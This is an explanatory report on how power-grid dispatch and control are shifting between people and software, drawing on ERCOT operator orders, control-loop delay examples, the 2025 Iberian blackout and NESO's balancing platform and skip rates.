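ERCOT doesn't publish a comparable count of the swaps, but it reports the orders every month. It adds up the hours each plant runs under an order. Software studies help identify which plants are needed, so the total is only a rough measure of human intervention.

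| Month | Total hours | To relieve congestion | To provide enough capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 426 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 390 | 390 | 0 |
| December 2025 (launch) | 130 | 107 | 23 |
| January 2026 (storm) | 340 | 286 | 55 |
| February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2026 | 328 | 99 | 229 |
| April 2026 | Fewer than in May | – | – |
| May 2026 | 387 | 84 | 303 |
| June 2026 | 436 | 146 | 290 |
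| July 2026 | 422 | 47 | 375 |

Total order hours fell after the launch, but the drop didn't last. ERCOT (2026) noted in March that February had been the first month in more than two years without any orders, and that orders had fallen significantly since the launch except during the storm. From May to July, order hours averaged 415 a month, about the same as in the two months before the launch.

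Part of the winter drop probably had other causes. Orders had already fallen by about half between September and October 2025. February was mild, with peak demand almost 11,000 MW below the previous February's, and there was little congestion to manage.

December is better evidence for the reform. Congestion rent rose that month, yet the hours ordered to relieve congestion fell by 73%. Those hours have stayed well below the November level in every month since, except January. This fits how co-optimization works. It can relieve a congested line by rearranging energy and reserves among available plants, but it can't help if too few plants are ready to run and the others need hours to start.

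November is an unreliable baseline, though, because ERCOT (2025) described that month's orders as only "nominally attributed" to congestion. Some of the later shift from congestion to capacity may therefore reflect a change in labelling.

The capacity orders returned for several reasons. ERCOT (2026) attributed the May increase to days when plant outages and weak midday wind coincided with high evening demand for power from other sources. In July, demand reached a Texas record of 91,134 MW, 9,400 MW above the previous July's peak (ERCOT, 2026). The summer total of orders might have been higher without the reform.

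To decide in the afternoon whether it will need another gas plant that evening, ERCOT also has to predict how much energy the batteries will have left. McDonald calls errors in this forecast a legitimate and growing problem. If the forecast is too low, ERCOT may start a plant it doesn't need.

The number of orders also depends on how cautious ERCOT chooses to be. From 2017 to 2020, it ordered between 202 and 613 hours a year. After a winter storm in February 2021, it adopted a policy of keeping more reserve available at all times, and the annual total has been in the thousands since. The six months of 2026 with exact figures already total about 1,900 hours.

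McDonald considers this policy excessive. ERCOT's immediately available reserves averaged over 11,000 MW in 2025, up from about 5,000 MW between 2016 and 2022. ERCOT responds that wind and solar output can drop and batteries can run out, so a large reserve at one moment doesn't guarantee enough later. McDonald replies that if these risks were substantial, shortages would have become more common, but they have become much rarer. ERCOT's extra orders may have prevented some shortages, though McDonald still finds a surplus in 2025 after adjusting for those orders.

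The choice of which plant holds reserve has most clearly moved to software. Grid Status notes that companies used to manage their reserve obligations across all their plants, while ERCOT's system now assigns reserve to each unit. People still set the policy on how much reserve to hold and how early to act on a worrying forecast. Since 2021, ERCOT has issued its orders further ahead on average, and the plants it calls on take almost seven hours to start, up from about three.

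## What goes wrong when layers run at similar speeds?

Two control layers that run at similar speeds can work against each other, because each reacts to changes that the other hasn't finished making. Merging the layers into one calculation removes that conflict but lets a single bad measurement affect everything the calculation controls. A grid can also fail without either problem if events move faster than people can respond. These failures are easy to confuse but need different remedies.

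### A plant and its controller

Suppose a power plant has to replace 100 MW of missing power. It has a time constant of 5 seconds, so it completes about 63% of any change within that time. A controller above it works like AGC, adding up the remaining error and raising its command until the error is gone:

5 · dy/dt = u − y

τ · du/dt = 100 − y

Here y is the plant's extra output, u is the command, and τ is the controller's time constant. The damping ratio of this loop is ½√(τ/5). The output approaches 100 MW without overshooting if the ratio is at least 1, but otherwise overshoots and swings around the target. The swings last longer as the ratio approaches zero.

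Dall'Anese and colleagues give roughly 100 seconds as the value of τ for traditional AGC. At that value, the damping ratio is about 2.2, and the plant takes almost five minutes to supply 95 MW but never overshoots. With τ at one second, the ratio is about 0.22. Output reaches 149 MW after seven seconds, falls to 76 MW, and rises to about 112 MW on the next swing. It overshoots because the fast controller keeps raising its command while the plant is still responding to earlier commands.

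So far the controller has had instant measurements. The last column shows how much delay the loop tolerates before the swings start to grow.

| Controller time constant | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 2.2 | None | 152 seconds |
| 20 seconds | 1.0 | None | 27 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 16 MW | 5.8 seconds |
| 1 second | 0.22 | 49 MW | 1.0 second |

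The swings grow once corrections arrive half a cycle late. Adding up the error already uses a quarter of a cycle. The plant's own lag uses part of the remaining quarter, and whatever is left is available for delay:

longest delay = (π/2 − arctan 5ω) / ω

Here ω is the frequency, in radians per second, at which a swing returns around the loop at its original size. In the slow loop, one cycle of that swing would take about ten minutes and the plant's lag is negligible, so nearly a quarter of the cycle is spare. In the fast loop, a cycle takes 15 seconds, and the plant's lag uses up more than 70% of the spare quarter-cycle.

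If a battery inverter with a time constant of 0.2 seconds replaces the plant, the one-second controller has a damping ratio of 1.1 and no longer overshoots. But the loop still tolerates only 1.4 seconds of delay, because that limit now depends almost entirely on the controller's speed.

### Where a person fits

Suppose a person takes a minute to read the error, decide on each new command and enter it. That delay is well within the limit for the 100-second controller, so the output would overshoot a little and then settle. For the one-second controller, it is about sixty times the limit, and the loop would be unstable however skilled the person was. To keep the loop stable with a one-minute delay, the controller's time constant has to be at least 41 seconds.

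On real grids too, human decisions typically belong to the slower layers, as Strenge, Schultz and colleagues (2020) note in *A multiplex, multi-timescale model approach for economic and frequency control*.

The model treats the person as a fixed delay inside the loop. People can also supervise a fast loop from outside, by setting its limits or switching it off, without having to keep up with every correction, but they still need enough time to notice that something is wrong.

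### PJM's fast signal for batteries

PJM, the mid-Atlantic system operator, ran into a conflict between two regulation signals. In 2012 it began sending a slow signal to conventional plants and a fast one, called RegD, to batteries and other quick resources. Because a battery can't discharge indefinitely, PJM designed RegD so that charging and discharging would roughly cancel over about 15 minutes.

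This worked well when the grid's error changed direction every few minutes. But if a 100 MW shortage lasts for half an hour, the batteries cover it for the first seven and a half minutes, delivering 12.5 MWh. To balance out, they then have to take back 12.5 MWh over the next seven and a half minutes, while the shortage continues. If they charge at 100 MW, the slower plants have to supply 200 MW. The actual signal changed more gradually, but it could still make batteries charge when the grid was short of power.

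The batteries responded correctly, but they recovered over the same minutes in which the slow plants were correcting the error. The two signals therefore overlapped in time, even though one was nominally much faster.

PJM first limited how much fast regulation it relied on. In January 2017 it also changed the signal so that batteries got their energy back only when the slower plants had room to supply it, and the two groups worked together. Battery owners complained to federal regulators that the new signal required more from their equipment than the signal they had built it for.

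### Voltage in Spain

The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal began as a voltage problem. Operators control voltage separately from frequency, which is nearly the same across a whole network, while voltage differs from place to place. Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without delivering net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power flows through them.

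Spain had three main ways to absorb reactive power. Large conventional plants had to adjust their absorption as the voltage changed. Renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between reactive power and output. If such a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power while producing 200 MW, it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 100 MW, even if the voltage is too high. Finally, control-room staff could connect large coils called shunt reactors.

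That day, most of the generation could not respond to voltage. According to NESO, 82% of it was renewable.

### Half an hour of manual corrections

Conditions on the Spanish grid were normal at noon on 28 April 2025, but at 12:03 power and voltage began to oscillate about once every 1.6 seconds. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, reports in *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) that its staff connected extra transmission lines, cut exports to France by 800 MW, and switched a direct-current link with France to constant power. The swings were too fast for anyone to counter each one by hand, but these changes helped them die out.

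The oscillation had lowered the average voltage, so staff also disconnected shunt reactors. When the oscillation returned at 12:16, they disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower oscillation appeared, in which large parts of the European grid swing against each other. Staff connected more lines and again cut exports, this time to both France and Portugal.

These actions stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. With lower exports, less power flowed through the lines. The cuts also fell mostly on solar plants in southern Spain, which absorbed less reactive power as their output dropped. Staff began reconnecting the reactors at 12:22.

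They also decided to start another conventional plant to help control voltage. The gas plant they chose needed an hour and a half to start and was due to be ready at 14:00, but the blackout came at 12:33.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, staff disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines, and twice changed the voltage settings of a direct-current link. Software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so its results can be out of date after a burst of switching. EPRI, an American research institute, did the work for Iberdrola and Endesa, power companies with an interest in who is blamed. EPRI also notes that the public reports don't identify the tools the Spanish control room had, so outdated results are a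 plausible difficulty but not an established cause.

### The last 84 seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided, and voltage was still within Spain's operating limits. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the same investigation, describe what happened next.

| Time | Event |
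|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise, and large renewable plants begin reducing output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems disconnect customers |
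| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada event and the loss of step with Europe.

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect each reactor manually and couldn't do so in time.

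Automatic systems did act in time, but they were built for a shortage of power, so they disconnect customers when frequency falls. Here the underlying problem was high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise voltage further by reducing the load on the lines. The systems in both countries worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. More than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours.

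### What the expert panel found

The investigation by 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators found no single root cause of the blackout. Their final report, quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, identifies ineffective voltage control in Spain as the key phenomenon. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Even much more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe.

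Several weaknesses combined. Renewable plants didn't adjust to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. pv magazine reports that operators had no live measure of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV, but some generators were only required to stay connected up to 435 kV. This left little or no margin between permitted operation and mass disconnection.

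Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. The Granada transformer's overvoltage protection acted when the 400 kV side was at only 417.9 kV, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual report. The voltage on the plant's side of such a transformer can differ from the voltage on the main grid. The panel also found that many protection settings in Spain didn't match the requirements or the needs of the system.

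The parties disagree about how much each weakness mattered. Red Eléctrica (2025) argues that its reactors worked correctly and can't replace the continuous voltage control that conventional plants were required to provide. EPRI emphasises planning and notes that the number of scheduled plants able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. One such plant had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica replaced it for the night but concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the day. Both arguments can be true, since a plan with few voltage-controlling plants depends heavily on each of them performing as required. The panel's mandate did not include assigning liability.

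The blackout was a failure of voltage control. Dispatch and AGC were still calculated separately, and that separation played no evident part in the collapse. The blackout therefore doesn't show that merging the two layers is dangerous.

Speed still mattered in Spain, even though the layers kept their separate tasks. Red Eléctrica notes that solar plants can change output within seconds when market prices change, before the grid's balancing mechanisms have responded. These changes alter line flows and therefore voltage. A market schedule could thus disturb voltage faster than staff could correct it, because part of the voltage control required someone to switch a reactor.

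### Inverters that oscillate or disconnect together

The first oscillation that day probably came from solar-plant control software. Red Eléctrica traced it to a single plant in Badajoz province producing about 250 MW. Voltage and network strength at the plant's connection point were acceptable, and nearby plants didn't show the same behaviour, so Red Eléctrica suspected a fault in the plant's internal controls. A later review found small swings at the same frequency from 10:30, an hour and a half before the large ones.

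The expert panel also blamed inverter controls, although Power Magazine's account gives the location only as a specific area of southern Spain. EPRI separately analyzed measurements from 74 points and placed the source closest to a substation in the Mérida area, also in Badajoz province. It called the result indicative because the measurements came from transmission lines, not the plants themselves. The region is therefore fairly certain, but the evidence that a single plant was the source is weaker.

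Here, a fast control loop disturbed the grid around it, as in the delay examples from Ghimire and colleagues. The disturbance contributed to the blackout indirectly, because the manual measures against it raised the voltage.

Rooftop solar systems caused a different problem. Their inverters disconnect when the local voltage gets too high, to protect equipment. Data from two manufacturers show that many rooftop systems disconnected as transmission voltage rose. Grid operators could not see or control most of these systems, so in the control room the disconnections looked like an increase in demand.

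Red Eléctrica found such an increase as early as 12:22, when demand on the transmission grid unexpectedly rose by about 845 MW. Nearly 700 MW of this rise occurred because installations smaller than 1 MW lost or reduced their output. In the minute before the Granada event, net demand on local networks rose by another 317 MW, partly for the same reason.

The rooftop inverters did not need to communicate to disconnect together, because they had similar thresholds and were exposed to high voltage at about the same time. Each disconnection made sense for the individual system, but the combined effect was like a large power plant shutting down without warning.

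### One error in a merged calculation

Many separate devices, such as rooftop inverters, can fail together because they share the same settings. A merged controller makes its decisions through a shared calculation, so an error in that calculation can affect all of them. A separate risk is that the controller can use up the safety margin by running at the cheapest operating point.

In January 2019, a frozen measurement misled German secondary control, but the damage was limited because secondary control could only move plants within the reserve that operators had set aside for it. A merged controller that also handles dispatch could use each plant's full range. Suppose an area has 500 MW of regulation reserve and 10,000 MW of plants that dispatch can adjust. A false reading could lead secondary control to misuse the 500 MW, while the merged controller could respond to the same reading by moving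 any of the 10,000 MW and changing the planned exchanges with neighbouring areas.

Separate layers also roughly check each other. If AGC pushes its plants far from their dispatch targets and keeps them there, an engineer can see that either the targets or the measurements are wrong. A merged controller has no separate target to compare with, so engineers lose this sign of an error.

Layers can share errors too. AGC and dispatch may use the same meters, and a fault in a forecast can affect both the day-ahead market and the plants available in real time. There is little operating evidence about merged controllers of this kind, and the Texas reform offers little guidance because it left AGC separate. Operators could reduce the risk by giving a merged controller independent measurements and limiting how far it can move plants before someone checks the result.

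### Can better models replace separation?

Many control engineers would say that the one-second controller failed because it was too simple, and that layers can run at similar speeds if the controller accounts for the process beneath it. The disturbance estimators that could speed up AGC use the same idea.

The plant in the first example supports this reply. Suppose the fast controller knows that the plant has a five-second lag. In addition to adding up the error, it can raise its command by five times the current error:

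u = ∫(100 − y) dt + 5 × (100 − y)

The two effects cancel the plant's lag exactly. The shortage now shrinks by 63% every second and the output never overshoots, even though the controller is nominally faster than the plant. The model doesn't have to be very accurate. If the plant's real time constant is 10 seconds instead of the modeled 5, the damping ratio is still about 0.95.

But the improved controller still tolerates only 1.6 seconds of delay, up from one second. A two-second communication delay that its designer overlooked would make the loop unstable. To get 100 MW quickly, the controller also starts by ordering 500 MW, and a plant near its maximum output can't deliver that much. A model can therefore replace much of the separation in speed between two machines, but it doesn't give a person a minute to respond.

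Engineers need tests to find what a model has left out. Dall'Anese and colleagues recommend designing a controller with a simple model, then testing it in a much more detailed simulation. If an omitted process turns out to matter, engineers add it to the simple model and repeat the design. EPRI suggests a similar exercise for control rooms, where operators could introduce oscillations into a simulated grid and look for dangerous responses.

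It is hard to know what to simulate. A test of the Spanish grid would have needed its plants' actual protection settings, many of which differed from the requirements, and the behaviour of rooftop inverters that no operator monitored. Even after the blackout, the expert panel had trouble getting good data from several Spanish generators and local network companies. Dall'Anese and colleagues also note that controllers that are each stable on their own can be unstable together, and that engineers still lack a general way to certify that the whole system is stable without every company's models and software. Each change to a device or its settings may require new tests.

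The panel recommends both faster control and measures that give people more time. It wants shunt reactors to switch automatically and renewable plants to respond to voltage. It also recommends a lower voltage ceiling, which would restore some margin, and smoother changes in plant output, so that voltage moves less abruptly. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the association's summary of the investigation, says the technology for the panel's solutions already exists.

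Automatic reactors could have acted within the 22 seconds, which was too little time for control-room operators to act. But people would still have to choose the voltages at which the reactors switch, and in Spain many of the plants that disconnected were following automatic settings that people had chosen badly.

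## Do control-room operators decide less as dispatch gets faster?

Control-room staff had no time to act during Spain's final cascade, but dispatch usually leaves operators a few minutes, so they can still take part in it. In Britain, engineers instructed most plants one at a time until December 2023. Software now chooses among many of the smaller plants and batteries, while engineers approve how much power it should find. The engineers pick fewer individual plants than before, but it is much less clear whether they have less to do.

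### One instruction at a time

British companies schedule their own plants, and NESO corrects the remaining imbalance through a market called the Balancing Mechanism. Plant and battery owners submit offers to raise their output and bids to lower it. When NESO accepts an offer or bid, it sends the plant or battery an instruction.

NESO's *Answers to your questions*, a collection of replies to the industry from 2023 and 2024, describes how three engineers shared this work. One handled conventional plants and wind farms in the north, another handled those in the south plus small units across the country, and the third, the national engineer, handled batteries and pumped storage. NESO calls these groups zones, although some are not based on location.

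Every five minutes an algorithm proposed a total for each zone, and the engineers turned it into instructions. For batteries, the engineers also had to estimate the total by hand until a software change planned for October 2024.

This way of working favoured large plants. Suppose the grid needs another 300 MW within minutes. An engineer can get it from one gas plant with a single instruction, or from ten 30 MW batteries with ten instructions. If each instruction takes 20 seconds, calling the batteries takes more than three minutes of a five-minute interval. An engineer with other problems to solve has a good reason to call the gas plant, even if it costs more.

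Engineers also couldn't see how much energy a battery had left. According to NESO's *Enhancing Energy Storage in the Balancing Mechanism*, they inferred it from the power limits owners declared, assuming a battery could sustain that power for 15 minutes. A 100 MW battery with 50 MWh left could run for half an hour, but its first instruction could last only 15 minutes.

NESO later extended the limit to 30 minutes. A new rule then required owners to report, by 5 November 2026, how many megawatt-hours each battery can deliver or absorb. In an early trial, the reported figures overstated what was available, so NESO changed the method to protect energy that owners had already promised to other services.

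Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy* gives evidence that effort as well as price affected which batteries the control room used. The control room had used larger batteries more because it could dispatch them in time. After the operator relaunched its tool for instructing many batteries at once, a battery's size no longer predicted how much the control room used it, and price had a greater effect.

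### How NESO counts a skip

A skip occurs when the control room accepts an offer or bid while a cheaper one is available. NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) explains the calculation with an example in which the control room needs 5 MWh and has eleven offers of 1 MWh each, numbered from cheapest to most expensive.

| | Offers |
|---|---|
| The cheapest 5 MWh | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| What the control room accepts | 1, 2, 5, 6, 9 |
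| Skipped | 3, 4 |

The control room skipped 2 of the 5 MWh, so the skip rate is 40%. NESO repeats this calculation for every five-minute period, separately for offers and bids.

The main skip rate excludes options that engineers couldn't have used, such as plants that need more than half an hour's notice, and actions that engineers took because of network limits. In the data NESO presented, this left about 5.0 of the 22.6 terawatt-hours (TWh) that the control room accepted, so the rate covers only about 22% of balancing by volume.

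The result depends heavily on these exclusions. A narrower version also leaves out plants providing a mandatory frequency service or moving into position to provide it. If that removes offer 3 and one of the expensive accepted offers from the example, the control room needs 4 MWh and has skipped 1 MWh, so the rate drops to 25% even though nobody acted differently.

In 2023, NESO had reported an even better figure, with 0.3–0.4% of actions taken out of price order without a recorded reason. Battery companies objected that NESO counted the limits of the control room's tools as a valid reason.

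Even the newer measure scores engineers' decisions with perfect hindsight and treats each five-minute period separately. Suppose a plant is cheap from 5:00 to 5:30 but needs several minutes to reach full output. To get full output for the whole half-hour, an engineer has to start raising it before 5:00, while the plant's price is still higher. Starting early can be the cheapest choice overall and still produce a skip.

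### Approving a total instead of a list

On 12 December 2023, NESO launched the Open Balancing Platform, which sends instructions to many units together. It started with batteries and small units. NESO set out the process shortly before the launch:

1. The existing algorithm calculates a target for each zone every five minutes.
2. The national engineer checks the targets and passes them to the zonal engineers.
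3. The engineer responsible for a zone accepts its target.
4. The platform divides the target among the units in that zone at the lowest cost.
5. The platform sends the instructions automatically.

The engineer therefore approves a total, say 300 MW from batteries, rather than each battery's share. NESO expected a typical run to produce 25–50 instructions. NESO could have sent more at once, but too large a change might have disturbed the frequency. Engineers could still instruct any unit by hand through the old system.

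An engineer could not realistically check every instruction. Fifty instructions in five minutes would leave six seconds for each, even if the engineer did nothing else. According to NESO's *Skip rates*, the platform can now send hundreds of instructions from one command, which would leave a second or less for each.

The same page compares the daily averages for the last quarter of 2023 with those for the first quarter of 2025:

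| | Energy dispatched | Number of instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | +425% | +1,347% |
| Small units | +31% | +72% |

Batteries received about 14 times as many instructions but moved only about five times as much energy, so the average instruction became roughly a third as large. Software can spread a target over many small adjustments, which an engineer working by hand would avoid. Britain also gained many batteries over this period, so not all of the growth is due to the platform.

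### From zones to the whole country

Meeting each zone's target at the lowest cost doesn't guarantee the lowest cost for the country. If the battery zone's target is too low, the platform can't use a cheap battery in place of an expensive gas plant in another zone. NESO's investigation found that the division between zones strongly affected skips.

National Dispatch Optimisation is meant to fix this. It chooses energy and frequency response together across the whole system, taking network limits into account. According to NESO's *Balancing Programme Webinar* (2026), in March 2026 it was producing advice every five minutes alongside the older algorithm it will replace. By May, NESO listed national optimization among the platform's functions.

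Another tool, optimization within a constraint, deals with one congested part of the network at a time. Engineers set how much power may flow across a boundary, and the software looks for the cheapest way to stay within that limit. The plant with the lowest price isn't always the cheapest choice, because plants differ in how much their cuts reduce the flow. Suppose NESO has to reduce the flow on a line by 100 MW. Plant A charges £40 per MWh to cut its output, but each megawatt it cuts takes only half a megawatt off the line. Plant B charges £60, and its whole reduction comes off the line. Plant A would have to cut 200 MW, at £8,000 an hour, while Plant B would have to cut only 100 MW, at £6,000 an hour.

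NESO postponed this tool from early 2026 to April–June so that it could first observe the national optimizer. The rest of the transition is also taking longer than planned. NESO's *Technology Stakeholder Focus Group* (2026) reported in May that scheduling and the main electronic link to plants still ran on the old systems. NESO postponed the link's transfer until later in 2026 and planned to complete the migration in December 2027. British engineers therefore worked with a mix of old and new software for most of 2026.

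### A lower skip rate, except in summer

At its January 2026 forum, NESO reported a skip rate of 32%, about ten percentage points lower than a year earlier.

| Month | Skip rate, offers and bids combined |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 43% |
| July 2025 | 42% |
| October 2025 | 36% |
| December 2025 | 32% |
| April 2026 | 31% |
| May 2026 | 30% |
| June 2026 | 35% |
| July 2026 | 39% |

The October figure is from NESO's report for that month, and the 2026 figures are from its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026). Modo Energy's *NESO Dispatch Transparency Event* (2026) gives a 2025 average of 39%.

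The rate averaged 31% from January to June 2026, down from 41% in the same months of 2025 and just above NESO's target of 30%, according to NESO's *Incentives June 2026 (Q1) Report* (2026). By July, most of that improvement had disappeared. NESO says engineers may have committed slower plants early to be safe and kept batteries back for later. When conditions changed, they didn't need some of the batteries they had saved.

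Much of the dispute over whether the platform works concerns batteries. Their skip rate had fallen by mid-2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). But in July it was about 44%, the same as a year earlier. Modo Energy reported in September that batteries had offered more than twice as much energy as in the previous summer, but that NESO had accepted almost the same amount as it did then.

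Separating offers from bids helps reconcile these accounts. Modo Energy's comparison covers offers to raise output. In July 2026, about 70% of the battery volume counted as cheapest under NESO's method consisted of bids, which make a battery discharge less or charge more. The control room accepted about 208 GWh of that cheapest volume, offers and bids together, up from 77 GWh a year earlier, but the supply of cheap battery energy grew just as fast.

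Skips cost less than the skip rate might suggest. NESO's January estimate was about £2.9 million a month, which is 3.5% of its energy balancing spending, or roughly £25 for each skipped megawatt-hour. This estimate uses the narrower measure. It is probably too high, because a battery that engineers use now may be empty when they need it later. NESO also estimated that the lowest possible skip rate is at least 21%, based on simplified analysis and limited data.

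### Batteries that engineers skip on purpose

Skipping a cheaper unit sometimes saves money. Suppose the lines out of a windy region are full for six hours. A battery there holds 50 MWh, which its operator plans to sell in the first hour. NESO can pay the operator £10 per MWh to hold back, or pay a wind farm £30 per MWh to reduce its output.

If NESO turns down the wind farm once and lets the battery discharge, it pays £1,500 and the battery has no energy left to sell. Turning down the battery instead costs £500, but the battery is still full an hour later, so its owner sells the same energy again and NESO has to pay again. Over six hours, this costs £3,000.

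NESO calls the battery's behaviour repetitive re-trading, which is a sensible way for the owner to make money but makes the congestion more expensive to manage. Engineers may therefore choose not to use the battery, which NESO records as a skip. A program that looked only at the current five minutes would get this decision wrong.

NESO is considering turning this judgement into a rule. Its shortlist includes using generators before storage behind a full line, and limiting how many times it dispatches a battery while the line stays full. It consulted the industry on the options from 29 October to 26 November 2026. If NESO adopts such a rule, software could apply it, and engineers would no longer have to make this choice during a shift.

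NESO also looked for other causes of skips, including individual operators' discretion, errors in wind forecasts, the old software's dispatch advice, and the new platform itself. Fewer skips don't necessarily mean that software has replaced bad human decisions, because some of the bad decisions came from software.

### More software and more engineers

NESO hired people while it was automating. It recruited new dispatch engineers, brought in others from elsewhere in the company, and added a round-the-clock position for an engineer who works only on batteries, which takes about five people to fill. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Dyke credits the fall in the skip rate to many changes together, including better data, operations and systems. The published figures can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the extra staff.

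In 2025, consultants carried out an independent review of scheduling and dispatch, studying the control room's data and processes and watching its engineers at work. Their 33 recommendations included both software that repeats instructions automatically and an additional national engineer. When NESO presented the results, it warned that the complexity of the work would "soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity" and proposed preparing the control room's data for AI tools.

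For its new jobs, NESO wants specialists who find and correct bad data, economists who predict how prices will affect demand, and staff who answer companies' questions about instructions. These people would influence dispatch without choosing any plant. Engineers also have a tool that shows them when skips occur. It may help them catch mistakes, but it also makes departures from price order more visible, which could discourage engineers from overruling the software even when they have a good reason.

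### Are people intervening more?

A faster grid with more wind and solar power could also need more human intervention. The volume of British balancing actions has more than doubled in a decade, and it rose by 17% between 2023/24 and 2024/25. According to Dyke, the control room took more than 200,000 actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds, which a few engineers could hardly have done manually. These totals show that the grid needs more correction, but not how many of the corrections a person chose.

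Other countries' figures have similar problems. In Germany, grid operators change power plants' planned output when lines would otherwise overload, which is called redispatch. According to figures from the Federal Network Agency, the German regulator, redispatch and the curtailment of renewables totaled roughly 7 TWh in 2014, 34 TWh in 2023 and 30 TWh in 2024. The agency changed how it counts these measures during that period, but the increase is too large for that change to explain. Operators plan much of this volume ahead of time with software, so more redispatch doesn't mean proportionally more manual decisions.

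Australia offers a clearer case of people overriding a market. The market operator, AEMO, can direct a plant to run even when its owner doesn't want to run it. It rarely did so until 2017, when it began regularly directing gas plants to stay on in South Australia, whose grid needed them for stability. In 2021 the local network company added four large spinning machines that provide stability without burning fuel. AEMO then needed only two large gas units online instead of four, but it still had to issue directions when low prices led owners to switch them off. New equipment can reduce the need for intervention by supplying stability that faster dispatch alone would not.

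Californian operators can also raise or lower the demand forecast that the market software uses, for example to have more plants ready for the evening, when solar output falls. The state's market monitor has documented a sharp rise in these adjustments since about 2017, and they have often exceeded 1,000 MW in the evening. They are much larger in the hour-ahead market than in the five-minute market. An operator can change the targets of many plants with one adjustment, so a count of human actions would miss most of this influence.

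In Texas, operators' orders to start extra plants fell after the 2025 reform and then returned. These cases contradict the simple claim that people are disappearing from dispatch, but none of them shows that people make a growing share of the decisions.

### Actions, shares and refusals

Suppose engineers in a control room make 100 choices an hour and software makes another 100. A few years later, the engineers make 150 and the software makes 1,350. The engineers now make 50% more choices, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 10%. Whether they decide less therefore depends on whether we count their choices or measure their share.

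Neither number measures whether people can refuse what the software proposes. An engineer who accepts one target an hour but could reject it has more control than one who makes many small choices within limits someone else set.

| Measure | Britain since December 2023 |
|---|---|
| Number of human actions | Unclear: software sends more of the instructions, but there is more balancing to do and more staff to do it |
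| Share of decisions | Lower for the choice among batteries and small units |
| Power to refuse | Still there: engineers accept zone targets and can instruct units by hand |

The share of decisions made by engineers would be easier to track if NESO published which instructions came from an engineer and which from the platform. A company asked for this in November 2023. NESO replied that its systems hold confidential data and are part of critical national infrastructure, and that it would discuss the request internally.

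### Do people check what they approve?

Operators' power to refuse the software's decisions matters little if they don't use it when the software is wrong. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in aviation and medicine. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

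In their review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found the same errors among experts and novices. They concluded that training and instructions can't prevent people from relying too heavily on automated advice. People monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, as they usually do in a control room.

Bainbridge (1983) described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Operators who only supervise a process get less practice at running it, but they must take over when the automation fails, often in unusual conditions. British engineers can still send instructions by hand, but as the platform does more, fewer of them will have recent experience of balancing the grid that way on a difficult evening.

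These studies didn't test grid engineers, who, unlike the students, can quickly see one kind of mistake. If an engineer accepts a total that is too low, frequency starts to fall within seconds and everyone in the room can see it. If the software picks the wrong batteries to supply the right total, frequency looks normal and the only immediate result is a higher cost. Engineers can therefore check totals much more easily than lists of instructions, and in the British process they are asked to accept totals.

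There is also some evidence that engineers didn't simply accept the software's advice. In September 2024, NESO said they were adjusting it manually, which made it hard to predict how much improving the advice would help. But the software still gave no advice for the battery zone, so engineers had to fill that gap themselves. Better evidence would be how often they reject a bad target when the software gives complete advice. A control room could measure this in a simulator by occasionally inserting a wrong target and recording whether anyone changes it.

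### Who answers for an approved instruction

Approval can be worth keeping even if engineers rarely catch an error, because an identifiable person has accepted a specific target at a specific time and the regulator can ask NESO to explain the decision. Software can improve the record of these decisions. NESO expected the platform to store the reasons for each choice as it was made, while an engineer in a hurry may write down little.

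The person who approves a dispatch risks being blamed for things they couldn't control. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An engineer who accepts 300 MW from batteries can reasonably answer for that total. But if the platform then divides it badly among 40 batteries, the people who designed, tested and approved the optimizer should answer for the division.

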